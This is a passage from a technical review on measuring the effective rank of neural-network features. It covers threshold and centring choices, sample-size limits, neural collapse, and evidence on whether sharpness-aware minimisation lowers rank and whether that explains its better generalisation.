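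Cut-offs on the singular values themselves raise the same issue. *CAST* (2025) assigns a rank to each layer of the language model GPT-2 by counting singular values above a cut-off, which it varies from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹. The first two layers have a rank of about 763 or 764 at every cut-off. The middle layers are highly sensitive to the cut-off, although the paper maintains that the overall pattern across layers persists for reasonable values. The choice of cut-off may therefore matter much more at some layers than at others, so checking its effect at a single layer is not enough.

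*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) tested local PCA on artificial data whose true dimension is known. Local PCA applies principal component analysis to small neighbourhoods of points and counts components in each. On sets of 5,000 points, the estimates varied considerably with the thresholding rule and with the rule's parameter. One rule did better than most overall but was less accurate than others on several datasets. These results concern intrinsic dimension, not the rank of a whole feature matrix, but they make it seem unlikely that a single threshold is right everywhere.

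### Skipping the centring step

Leaving out the centring step has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Let X be the feature matrix before centring, $\mu$ the mean feature vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Then

$\frac{1}{n}X^\top X = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$

The term $\mu\mu^\top$ adds one direction, and its size is the squared length of the mean. Write R for that squared length divided by the total variance. If the mean is much larger than the spread and points at right angles to the directions of variation, it becomes the first component, and the total grows by a factor of 1 + R. A count to the share $\tau$ may then leave out 1 + R times as much of the real variance as before. It equals one plus the centred count at a lower share $\tau'$, where

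$1 - \tau' = (1 - \tau)(1 + R)$

If the mean is three times as long as the typical distance of a point from it, then R = 9, and the rank at 99% without centring is one more than the rank at 90% with centring. For the power-law layer with $\alpha$ = 1.5, skipping centring lowers the 99% rank from 508 to 41. For models A and B, it changes the 99% ranks from 12 and 4 to 2 and 5, which reverses their order.

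When the mean lies partly along the directions of variation, the eigenvalues of centred and uncentred data are related in a less simple way. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) derives general relations between them. If the features form K separate clusters, centring can remove as little as one direction. *Fast estimation of Gaussian mixture components via centering and singular value thresholding* (2026) notes that centring lowers the rank of K cluster centres from K to K − 1, and that the direction it removes is the dominant one.

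Ghosh and colleagues define their covariance matrix without subtracting the mean. The formula of Moalla and colleagues has no centring step either, and if their code follows it, the components they count at the 99% threshold may capture less than 99% of the variance around the mean. If the mean grew faster than the spread during training, that share would also change, and the measured rank would fall even if the centred spectrum kept its shape.

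Leaving the features uncentred need not change the conclusions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that its gains in entropy rank and participation ratio over a baseline also hold without centring, though the absolute values are smaller. Rescaling the features can also change the measurements. When Gong and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, on six datasets, the highest rank fell from 2.41 to 1.69 times that of the last layer.

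### What to report

Each network's full cumulative-variance curve, averaged over training runs, is the most informative result to publish. It takes no extra computation, because the threshold rank is already read off this curve. Readers can see whether the curves cross and find the rank at any threshold. Plotting the unexplained share of variance on a logarithmic scale helps, because differences between 99% and 99.9% are hard to see on a linear scale.

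If there is room only for numbers, ranks at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% would show a reversal like that of models A and B, though not every possible crossing. They should be reported with the number of inputs, the number of features and whether the features were centred. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, a paper from outside machine learning, comes close to this standard. It includes threshold-free measures and also repeats the calculations on centred data, for 17 kinds of dynamics on 14 networks.

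## How much does the rank depend on the inputs, the sample size and the layer?

Even with the definition and threshold fixed, a trained network's effective rank depends on the choice of inputs, the sample size and the layer. Replacing training images with test images changes the rank little in the middle of the network but can change it considerably at the end. Too few inputs cap the rank regardless of what the network has learned. In the last layer of a classifier, the number of classes can almost completely determine the rank.

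### Training images and test images

Andriushchenko and colleagues counted components on training images, so SAM might have lowered the rank only for images the network had already seen. To check, they trained two versions of ResNet-18 that differ in where the non-linearity sits within each block. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with five values of rho from 0 to 0.6, and the other on CIFAR-100 with five values from 0 to 1.2. At the end of training, they computed the 99% count on both the training and test sets. They found nearly equal counts at every value of rho and concluded that the low-rank effect extends to unseen images.

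One would expect similar training and test ranks in a middle layer, because both sets of images come from the same collection and features at that depth mostly respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, which occur in both. The network also trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of its images, which makes it harder to learn features specific to any single image. However, the agreement may be partly due to the similar sample sizes. The training ranks in the paper come from 10,240 images and the CIFAR test sets contain 10,000, so if the number of images limits the rank, it limits both almost equally.

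The effective ranks measured on training and test images are less likely to agree in the last layer, because the training loss acts on that layer directly. Minimising the loss moves training images of the same class closer together, but test images may not cluster as closely.

### A ceiling set by the sample

The exact rank of a centred feature matrix with n inputs and d features cannot exceed the smaller of n − 1 and d, because n points span at most n − 1 directions after centring. The 99% threshold rank, the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, has a slightly lower ceiling. If m directions carry variance, the strongest k of them hold at least k/m of the total, so the threshold rank is at most 0.99m, rounded up. For example, a layer with 1,000 equally strong directions has a 99% threshold rank of 990 with unlimited inputs, but at most 99 with 101 inputs.

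Small samples also lower the count well below the ceiling. Principal component analysis fits its directions to the sample, so the first few components capture random variation in the sample as well as real structure. On average they account for too large a share of the variance, and the running total reaches 99% with too few components.

The table shows the ceiling for the sample sizes that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. MS-COCO is a set of captioned photographs on which they trained an image network and a text network together.

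| Experiment | Inputs (n) | Features (d) | Highest possible 99% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR, third block, flattened | 10,240 | 16,384 | 10,137 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 12,800 | 768 | 761 |
| Image and text networks on MS-COCO | 1,280 | 768 | 761 |

The first row depends on an inference about how Andriushchenko and colleagues turned each layer's output into a list of features, which they do not specify. At its middle layers, a convolutional network such as ResNet-18 produces a grid of numbers for each channel, with one number for each region of the image. In the usual version for CIFAR, the third block has 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. Averaging each grid leaves 256 features, while flattening all the grids into a single vector gives 16,384. Andriushchenko and colleagues must have flattened the grids, because they report ranks between 4,383 and 7,633 for networks trained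 with two later variants of SAM, and averaging would leave at most 2,048 features in any layer of a standard ResNet.

The number of images therefore limits the rank for a ResNet-18 of the usual width, since the sample has 10,240 images and the layer has 16,384 features. The highest reported rank, 7,633, is three quarters of the largest value that the sample allows. That rank depends on the sample as well as the layer, and using all 50,000 training images would probably have raised it. The lower ranks in that range come from a smaller ResNet, which may have a different maximum. If the experimenters had averaged the grids, the rank of the same ResNet-18 block could not have exceeded 254.

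Comparisons between values of rho are more reliable than the values themselves, because each comparison uses the same number of images for every network. Sample size is also less of a concern for ViT-B/16, which has almost 17 inputs per feature, than for the MS-COCO networks, which have fewer than two.

### A formula for the participation ratio

For the participation ratio, the effect of sample size has a simple approximate form. Chun, Canatar and colleagues derive it in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Write P for the number of inputs, Q for the number of features, $\gamma_{\text{naive}}$ for the ratio computed in the ordinary way, and $\gamma$ for the value that unlimited inputs and features would give. Then, on average,

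$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$

With 1,000 inputs, 768 features and a true value of 500, the three terms are 1/1,000, 1/768 and 1/500. They add up to about 0.0043, so the ordinary calculation gives about 232, less than half the true value. With 100 inputs it gives about 75, and with 10,000 inputs about 294.

The first term has an intuitive origin. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the feature vectors of inputs i and j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Leaving centring aside, the participation ratio equals

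$\gamma_{\text{naive}} = \frac{\left(\text{average of } K_{ii}\right)^2}{\text{average of } K_{ij}^2 \text{ over all pairs}}$

In a sample of P inputs, one pair in every P matches an input with itself, which would never happen with unlimited inputs. If all the feature vectors are about equally long, the squared inner product of such a pair is as large as the whole numerator, so these pairs add about 1/P to the inverse of the ratio. By the same argument, pairs that match a feature with itself add about 1/Q.

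The formula assumes that P, Q and $\gamma$ are large and that neither the inputs nor the features differ much in overall strength. Chun and colleagues show that if some inputs produce much longer feature vectors than others, a smaller effective number of inputs replaces P. For instance, if half of 1,000 inputs gave features near zero, the effective number would be 500, and the result in the example would fall from 232 to 189.

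A limited sample also shrinks the measured differences between networks. Suppose two very wide layers have true participation ratios of 500 and 5,000. With 1,000 inputs, the ordinary calculation gives about 333 and 833. The layers stay in the same order, but a tenfold difference shrinks to a factor of 2.5. Something similar probably happens to the threshold ranks of the flattened ResNet layers, though this formula does not cover them.

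Whether to correct for the 1/Q term depends on whether the features are a sample from a larger population. Neuroscientists record a few hundred cells out of millions, so it makes sense for them to estimate the value for the whole population. An artificial layer with 768 units has no other units to account for. If the question is how many directions this layer uses, the right target in the example is about 303, the value for unlimited inputs and the 768 actual features. The value of 500 is for a hypothetical, infinitely wide layer from which the 768 units are a random draw.

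### The corrected estimator

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by writing the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of activations, leaving out products in which two indices refer to the same input or the same feature. This makes each average unbiased. Centring adds products that involve four different inputs, so the method needs at least four. The code avoids a slow loop over all combinations by summing over everything and then subtracting the terms with repeated indices. Dividing one unbiased average by the other reintroduces a small bias, which the researchers find negligible compared with the original. One variant corrects only for the sampling of inputs and another only for the sampling of features. The inputs can also be weighted, which helps when a set of photographs has too many from one category.

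On artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the corrected estimator gave a value close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. For 200 inputs and 100 features, the formula predicts that the ordinary calculation would give only about 29, even without the noise. The true value is unknown for the four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans, but the corrected estimate changed least when part of the data was discarded.

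The language-model test used Llama 3, whose layers have 4,096 features, and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Chun and colleagues computed the dimension of the last layer for each language on random subsets of the sentences and averaged over languages. Correcting only for the sampling of inputs worked as well as the full correction. Correcting only for features did no better than the ordinary calculation, as expected, since the experiment used every unit. They then compared all the layers using a tenth of the sentences, about 48, which limits the ordinary participation ratio to at most 47. The ordinary ratio greatly underestimated the dimension at this size, but it correctly showed the dimension rising towards the middle of the network and then falling. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers that the ordinary one missed.

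This estimator corrects the participation ratio but not the threshold rank. The participation ratio depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares, and both can be estimated without bias from a modest sample. The 99% threshold rank also depends on how the small eigenvalues trail off. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that the number of components given by the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance. Reaching 99% therefore requires many weaker directions, which a small sample estimates worst. The usual remedy for the threshold rank is to measure it on growing subsets of the inputs and check whether it levels off.

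Getting similar ranks from several subsets of the same size doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, studied a different quantity, the distance between two networks' representations. They found that the standard estimate has low variance but a large bias, so separate samples can give very similar but wrong values.

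### Neural collapse fixes the last-layer rank

More inputs do not help with a second ceiling, which comes from training itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers from three families of architecture on seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this late phase the last-layer features of the training images approached a simple arrangement, which has four parts:

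1. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

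Parts 1 and 2 determine the rank. The covariance of the features is the sum of a between-class part, which describes how the class means spread around the common centre, and a within-class part, which describes how the points spread around their own class means:

$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$

As each class shrinks to a point, $\Sigma_W$ vanishes and only the class means are left. For three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane. For ten classes, they span nine directions, which have equal variance because the arrangement is symmetric. Eight of the nine hold only 89% of the total variance, so the 99% count is 9. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the count is 99.

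Andriushchenko and colleagues observed almost this in the last block of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The rank converged to 10 with ordinary training, while with SAM it started lower and ended slightly above 10. The difference between 9 and 10 may come from uncentred features, whose mean adds a direction, or from slight remaining within-class variance.

A little within-class variance can raise the rank a lot. Suppose it makes up 2% of the total variance and is spread evenly over 500 directions beyond the nine class directions. The nine class directions then explain 98%, and reaching 99% takes 250 of the others, for a rank of 259. The 99% count is 9 only when within-class variance outside the nine directions is 1% of the total or less.

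In a fully collapsed network, the last-layer rank is set by the number of classes in the training set. Two CIFAR-10 networks of very different quality would both have a rank of about 9 or 10, and a CIFAR-100 network would have a rank about ten times higher even if its features were no better. This is why Andriushchenko and colleagues took their main measurements at the third of ResNet-18's four blocks.

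### How complete is the collapse?

Collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in the original experiments the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced ImageNet. The 99% count is 9 at the MNIST ratio. On the reduced ImageNet, more than half the variance lies within classes, so the number of classes no longer determines the rank.

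The ratio also changes with training time. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the same ratio for ResNet-50 on two image datasets and for the language model BERT on two text datasets. The ratio fell in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly constant, and did not approach zero even after more than three times the standard number of training steps. Experimenters therefore need to measure whether a last layer has collapsed.

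Collapse also depends on whether the inputs are training or test images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training error was zero and the loss was close to zero. For both training and test images, they measured the average squared distance of features from their class means, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from their centre. This ratio became very small for training images in many settings, though not all, but did not become negligible for test images in any setting.

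They distinguish a strong and a weak form of test collapse. In the strong form, the network maps every test image to the point of its correct class. They argue that this is practically impossible, because their definition requires it for training sets of every size, so a network trained on ten images would have to yield the best possible classifier. In the weak form, the network maps each test image to one of the class points, whether or not it is the correct one. They clustered the test features to look for this and did not find it either.

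Hui and colleagues did not compute ranks, but it follows from the covariance sum that if $\Sigma_W$ vanishes for training images but not for test images, the 99% count can be 9 on the training set and several times higher on the test set. The near-agreement in the middle of ResNet-18 therefore does not carry over to the last layer, and a last-layer rank is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which inputs were used.

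The gap depends on the size of the training set. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the variance of test features fell and that of training features rose. They attribute the rise to stopping training at a finite time, and expect the training variance to reach zero eventually for every size. The narrower gap is consistent with a theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), which bounds the difference between within-class variance on the training images and on the whole distribution by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training images per class. Other things equal, the bound is about three times looser for CIFAR-100 (500 images per class) than for CIFAR-10 (5,000).

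Test images also cluster more tightly in networks that classify them more accurately. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) discusses experiments in which a fully connected network classified about 60% of test images correctly by the nearest class mean, with a normalised within-class variance of about 0.5. For a convolutional network, the figures were about 85% and 0.25. The review concludes that collapse on test images depends on the data, the optimiser and the kinds of solution the network tends to learn. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, when the classes are well separated, a particular two-stage training procedure leads to both approximate collapse on the training set and a test error that shrinks as the training set grows.

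These results weaken the contrast that Hui and colleagues drew but do not remove it. Photographs are rarely as well separated as the theorem requires. Hui and colleagues point out that a lower test variance is partly the same finding as a lower test error, because widely scattered test features would make the classifier's decisions noisy.

### Earlier layers

The labels also affect layers before the last one. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images and tracked the variance ratio at each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. They call this pattern "cascading collapse" and present it as preliminary because the evidence comes from one small network. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) provides stronger evidence from networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets, with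 results averaged over ten random seeds. Once training was under way, a closely related ratio was lower in deeper layers, and it fell at every layer as training continued. At the last hidden layer, it ended two to three orders of magnitude below its starting value.

Measuring the rank one block earlier weakens the effect of collapse but does not remove it. The rank at the third of four blocks still partly reflects the number of classes and the length of training, so comparisons between networks that differ in either are hard to interpret. No single layer is right for every network, because the collapsed region might extend over several blocks in a deeper model. A profile of the rank across all layers shows where the region begins.

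### Which vector a transformer provides

Transformers divide an image into patches or a text into word fragments, called tokens, and keep a separate vector for each token at every layer. To get one row per input, the experimenter must also pick one token or average over all of them.

For the MS-COCO networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured rank at the first token, because the pretrained model classifies from it. In the image network, this rank is very small in the first blocks and grows with depth. They attribute the low initial rank to the positional encoding, a marker of the token's place in the sequence, which is the same for every input at the first layer. The first token contains no information about the image until later layers copy some into it, so its low rank in the early blocks does not indicate how much the network as a whole retains about the image.

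Chun and colleagues used the last token of each sentence because the sentences differ in length. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token is also the only one whose vector can depend on the whole sentence. The first token's vector can depend only on that token, so if every text starts with the same special marker, the first-token vectors are identical and their centred rank is zero.

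That opening marker distorts the effective rank when the rows of the matrix are the tokens of a single text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested six language models on mathematical word problems and measured the entropy of the singular values at each layer. In the middle layers, the marker's vector becomes very large and the entropy drops sharply before recovering. The paper identifies these large activations as the main cause of the apparent compression, because one huge row creates one dominant direction. Chun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the dimension in Llama 3 was highest towards the middle layers. The two results need not conflict, because the matrix Chun and colleagues used has a row for every sentence rather than every token.

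Averaging over tokens does not avoid the problem. The marker's vector is nearly the same for every text, so centring would remove it if all the texts had equal length. But averaging divides this vector by the number of tokens, so it contributes more to short texts than to long ones. When text lengths vary, the largest principal component of the averaged features could be little more than a measure of text length.

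## Does rank fall when a training method improves generalisation?

Effective rank often falls when a training method improves generalisation. For example, image classifiers trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) usually make fewer test errors than those trained without it and have a lower threshold rank in their middle layers. However, rank keeps falling when SAM's perturbation radius, rho, is so large that test errors rise again, and forcing a network to use fewer directions does little to improve accuracy. The lower rank is probably a side effect of SAM rather than the reason it improves generalisation.

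### Depth and low rank

Huh and colleagues argued in 2021 that a bias towards low rank could help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise. They conjectured that, as a network gets deeper, a larger share of its possible weight settings gives low-rank features, so training is more likely to end at one of those settings.

One study used networks without non-linear functions to separate the effect of depth from that of flexibility. If no layer is too narrow, a stack of linear layers can express exactly the same functions as a single layer, so any difference between shallow and deep stacks comes from how the weights are arranged. Across 4,096 sets of random weights, stacks of up to 16 layers had a lower entropy-based rank the deeper they were. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound when the layers are multiplied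 together. Deeper stacks also had a lower rank after training, with every optimiser tried. Shallow stacks tended towards a higher rank even when they started from weights with the low rank typical of 32 layers.

Low rank did not always help. In one experiment, networks of several depths all fitted the training data perfectly, but those with 4 or 8 layers did better on held-out data than shallower or deeper ones. Huh and colleagues expect the bias towards low rank to help when the function to be learned has low rank, and to hurt when it has high rank or the network is too deep.

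"The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks" reports a test on photographs that replaces each weight matrix with a product of several matrices, which adds depth without adding to the functions the network can represent. In a six-layer network, a fourfold expansion raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.9% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10. An eightfold expansion gave smaller gains of 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a twofold expansion added 1.8 points to the 8-layer AlexNet, 0.9 to a 10-layer ResNet and 0.4 to an 18-layer one. Networks with 34 or more layers did not gain, presumably because they already have a strong low-rank bias.

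The same experiments also give reason to doubt that the low rank produced these gains. When Huh and colleagues trained the six-layer network with an explicit penalty on effective rank, accuracy changed by 0.0 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 0.2 on CIFAR-100. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which does not target rank, added 0.5 and 3.0 points. Huh and colleagues suggest that extra layers also change the path of gradient descent, which a penalty cannot reproduce.

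More recent work confirms that depth lowers rank but gives less support to the idea that this improves generalisation. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) attached classifier heads of different depths to a 20-layer ResNet, trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured the rank of the matrix of average outputs for each class. With a one-layer head, the rank was about one less than the number of classes, as in neural collapse, and deeper heads lowered it. Networks with a lower rank generally did worse on unseen data.

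The proposed explanation is that when a deeper head leaves fewer dimensions than neural collapse needs, some classes must sit closer together, which gives the classifier a smaller margin for error. Higher rank does not always mean better generalisation, since networks with random weights can have a high rank and still generalise poorly. The result also concerns the classifier's output, where the number of classes sets a natural minimum rank, so it provides little evidence about whether a middle layer can lose some of its thousands of directions without harm.

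### SAM and the rank of ResNet features

Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training method. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a ResNet that applies its non-linearity before each layer's weights, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each run made 200 passes through the training set, with images randomly cropped and mirrored.

The experiments used two training recipes. The minimal setting is plain gradient descent on batches of 256 images, with a small learning rate of 0.05. The state-of-the-art setting starts from a learning rate of 0.1 and cuts it tenfold twice. It also adds momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Comparing the two helps rule out that SAM lowers the rank only by interacting with one of these additions.

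For each dataset and recipe, they trained networks with a range of rho values. Small values, usually between 0.05 and 0.2, improved generalisation, while values above about 0.5 slightly worsened it. They measured the 99% threshold rank at the third of the four blocks because neural collapse affects the last.

On all three datasets and with both recipes, test error fell and then rose as rho increased, while rank fell throughout. The rank trend was the same with batches of 512 and 1,024 images, on test images, and at other variance thresholds. Without cropping and mirroring, the relation between rho and rank was unclear, even with weight decay.

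The gap in rank between SAM and ordinary training was present throughout training. With the state-of-the-art recipe, however, the rank dropped suddenly at the start and then rose gradually, with or without SAM. Andriushchenko and colleagues traced this pattern to the large initial learning rate. A researcher comparing networks at different points in training could therefore mistake the effect of the learning rate for an effect of the training method.

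The paper gives exact figures on CIFAR-10 for two later variants of SAM. ASAM adjusts the perturbation to the scale of the weights, and GAM seeks flat regions by controlling the size of the gradient. The ASAM network is smaller, so its ranks can't be compared with those of the GAM network.

| ASAM rho | Test error | Threshold rank | GAM rho | Test error | Threshold rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
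| 0 | 7.29% | 5,048 | 0 | 4.04% | 7,633 |
| 0.5 | 6.53% | 4,801 | 0.2 | 3.65% | 7,381 |
| 1.0 | 6.38% | 4,699 | 0.4 | 3.64% | 7,303 |
| 2.0 | 7.12% | 4,578 | 0.8 | 3.81% | 6,897 |
| 4.0 | 10.64% | 4,383 | 1.6 | 4.81% | 6,927 |

With ASAM, raising rho from 0 to 1.0 lowers the rank by 6.9% and the error by 0.91 points. Raising it from 1.0 to 4.0 lowers the rank by another 6.7%, but the error rises by 4.26 points. Almost equal falls in rank therefore accompany a decrease in error in the first range and a larger increase in the second. The networks at rho = 0 and rho = 2.0 have similar errors, although their ranks differ by 9%. The results for GAM are similar, except that its rank rises slightly at the end, from 6,897 to 6,927.

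Across the five ASAM networks, Kendall's tau between rank and test error is −0.2, and for GAM it is 0. Five networks are too few for either figure to mean much, but they illustrate how a correlation over a whole grid of settings can hide a strong relation over part of it. Someone who tested only rho = 0 and rho = 1.0 would conclude that lower rank means better generalisation.

Rank could still matter even though the error is U-shaped. A moderate reduction in rank might remove noise from the features while a large one removes useful information, in which case the best network would have an intermediate rank. Testing this requires changing the rank without changing rho.

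### Transformers and the Mixer exception

Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared pretrained ImageNet classifiers from a public library, trained with and without SAM. The table gives the threshold ranks for ViT-B/16 and for Mixer-B/16, a network of similar size that uses fully connected layers instead of attention to exchange information between image patches.

| Position in the network | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, SAM | Mixer-B/16, standard | Mixer-B/16, SAM |
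|---|---|---|---|---|
| After half of the blocks | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| After three quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
| Last block | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

In ViT-B/16, SAM lowers the rank by 16% halfway through the network and by about 9% at each of the other two positions. The largest reduction across all the models, from 595 to 314, is in the larger ViT-L/16, after three quarters of its blocks. Neural collapse is not a concern at the last block here, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and these layers have fewer features.

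The Mixer is the one exception. After three quarters of its blocks, its rank is 477 with SAM and 301 with standard training, although SAM lowers the rank at the other two positions. The 301 may be the unusual number, because the rank of the standard Mixer falls from 425 at the halfway point, while the rank of every vision transformer with standard training rises between those positions. Someone who measured only the three-quarter point would conclude that SAM raises the rank.

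The library models broaden the evidence, but they do not include a sweep over rho, so they cannot show where further reductions in rank start to hurt. The rho values used were also small, for instance 0.2 for ViT-B/16, and Andriushchenko and colleagues expect larger ones to lower the rank further.

### How SAM switches neurons off

To find out why the rank falls, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned to their small two-layer network, whose 100 hidden ReLU neurons learn to imitate a "teacher" network with three neurons. Its output is

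$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{100} a_j\,\sigma(z_j), \qquad z_j = \langle w_j, x\rangle$

where $w_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron j. The number $z_j$ is the neuron's pre-activation, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. Write r for the error $f(x) - y$ on one example and $\ell$ for its squared loss.

SAM takes the gradient at a point a short distance uphill. For small rho, this gradient is approximately that of a modified loss:

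$\nabla \ell\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell}{\|\nabla \ell\|}\right) \approx \nabla\left[\ell(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell(\theta)\|\right]$

SAM therefore behaves like ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. In this network, the length depends directly on the activations:

$\|\nabla \ell\| = |r|\,\|\nabla f\|, \qquad \|\nabla f\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma(z_j)^2 + \|x\|^2 \sum_{j:\,z_j>0} a_j^2$

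The first sum appears because the gradient with respect to an outgoing weight $a_j$ is the error times the activation of neuron j. One way to shorten the gradient is thus to make the activations smaller. Working out the update for $w_j$ gives two parts. One fits the data as ordinary training does, with a larger effective learning rate. The other changes the pre-activation by

$\Delta z_j = -\eta\rho\,\frac{|r|\,\|x\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|}\,\sigma(z_j)$

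where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This change is never positive, so every SAM step pushes active neurons towards zero. The push grows with rho and with the size of the error, which makes it strongest early in training, and it does not act on a neuron that is already off.

Because the push is proportional to the activation, it normally shrinks a positive pre-activation without taking it below zero on that example. The rest of the fall must come from the data-fitting part or from updates on other examples. The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect better than it explains how many neurons become completely inactive.

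In the experiment, at the highest rho, 0.6, only 10 of the 100 neurons responded to any training example. The other 90 left columns of zeros in the feature matrix, so the exact rank could not exceed 10, and the threshold rank at 99.99% fell from 19 to 4. The rank fell because whole neurons stopped responding. Sparse activity alone would not have done this, since a large matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank even though almost every entry is zero.

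Test error in this small network was also U-shaped in rho. The effect differs from that of weight decay, because the weight vectors grew longer as rho increased. Replacing full SAM with only the gradient-length penalty reproduced the fall in rank and in active neurons, which supports the approximation. Networks with tanh or absolute-value non-linearities behaved similarly.

### Where this account stops working

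Part of the mechanism carries over to deep networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-18 that applies a ReLU after each addition, and counted a unit as active if it reached at least 5% of the largest feature value on some training image. At rho = 0.6, 77% of the units in the last block were active, compared with 100% under ordinary training. But the rank and the number of active units varied somewhat differently with rho, so inactive units are probably not the whole explanation.

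The explanation fails in the vision transformer trained on MS-COCO. Each block in this network adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. The stream does not pass through a non-linearity after each addition, so an inactive unit inside one block does not create a column of zeros in the stream. The stream had no such columns, and the number of active units inside the blocks did not fall as rho increased.

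Most of the reduction came from attention, the part of a block that moves information between patches. Nearly every attention layer raised the rank of the stream, but by less when rho was higher. The fully connected layers between them sometimes raised the rank and sometimes lowered it. SAM also lowered the rank of the text features when the pretrained text network was frozen and only a single linear layer on top of it was trained, although that layer has no neurons that could switch off. SAM apparently lowers rank through different mechanisms in different architectures, and no one has derived the attention effect as they have the two-layer case.

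### Forcing the rank down without SAM

The MS-COCO experiment also allowed a test of cause and effect. There the error is the share of photographs or captions that the networks fail to match within a batch of 128 pairs. SAM lowered both the error and the rank of the last layer. To lower the rank without SAM, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the last weight matrix of each network with a product of two narrower ones:

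$W = UV$

U and V share an inner dimension h, which is a bottleneck because the output can vary in at most h directions across all inputs. Networks were trained with different values of h, with everything else unchanged.

| Retrieval error | Ordinary training | With bottleneck | Improvement with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 23.3% | 22.7% | 4.7 points |
| Text | 22.2% | 22.9% | 3.0 points |

The bottleneck improved one error by 0.6 points and worsened the other by 0.7. This is strong evidence against the simplest causal explanation, that fewer directions at the last layer produce better retrieval. Huh and colleagues similarly found that a rank penalty gave almost no benefit, using different data and a different way of lowering the rank.

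The test is limited because the bottleneck constrains only the last layer, while SAM lowers the rank at several. The bottleneck also fixes the number of directions in advance, whereas SAM may adapt that number to the data, as Andriushchenko and colleagues emphasise. The choice of directions could therefore matter even if their number does not. The test also doesn't show whether SAM's improvement depends on the lower rank. Testing that would require training with SAM while keeping the rank high and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

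### Later work on SAM and rank

*Momentum-SAM* (2024) examined the low-rank hypothesis for a variant of SAM that avoids a second gradient computation by perturbing the weights along the momentum direction. In a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the feature rank was 5,019 with ordinary training, 4,775 with SAM and 3,791 with the variant. The paper interprets the variant's larger reduction as a sign of more distinct, task-specific features. However, the largest eigenvalue of the loss curvature also fell, from 15.19 with ordinary training to 5.18 with SAM and lower still with the variant. Because rank and curvature fell in the same order across the three methods, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

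Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, also varied the optimiser and found the opposite association between rank and accuracy. They combined SAM with either AdamW, a standard optimiser, or Muon, which gives nearly equal weight to all the directions in which it updates a weight matrix. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 over a range of rho and measured the entropy rank of the centred feature covariance in an early and a late block.

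The Muon networks reached the best validation accuracy and had the higher feature rank near their best settings. When rho became too large, feature rank and accuracy fell together. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a loss of capacity to represent the data. They suggest that a higher rank may let Muon benefit from stronger perturbations, but leave a full explanation to later work. The learning rate and weight decay came from a search with AdamW alone, and the experiments cover only one small network.

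These results need not conflict with the original SAM study. Increasing rho lowers the rank under a given optimiser, while switching to a better optimiser can raise it. Whether higher rank goes with higher or lower accuracy therefore depends on what the experimenter varies.

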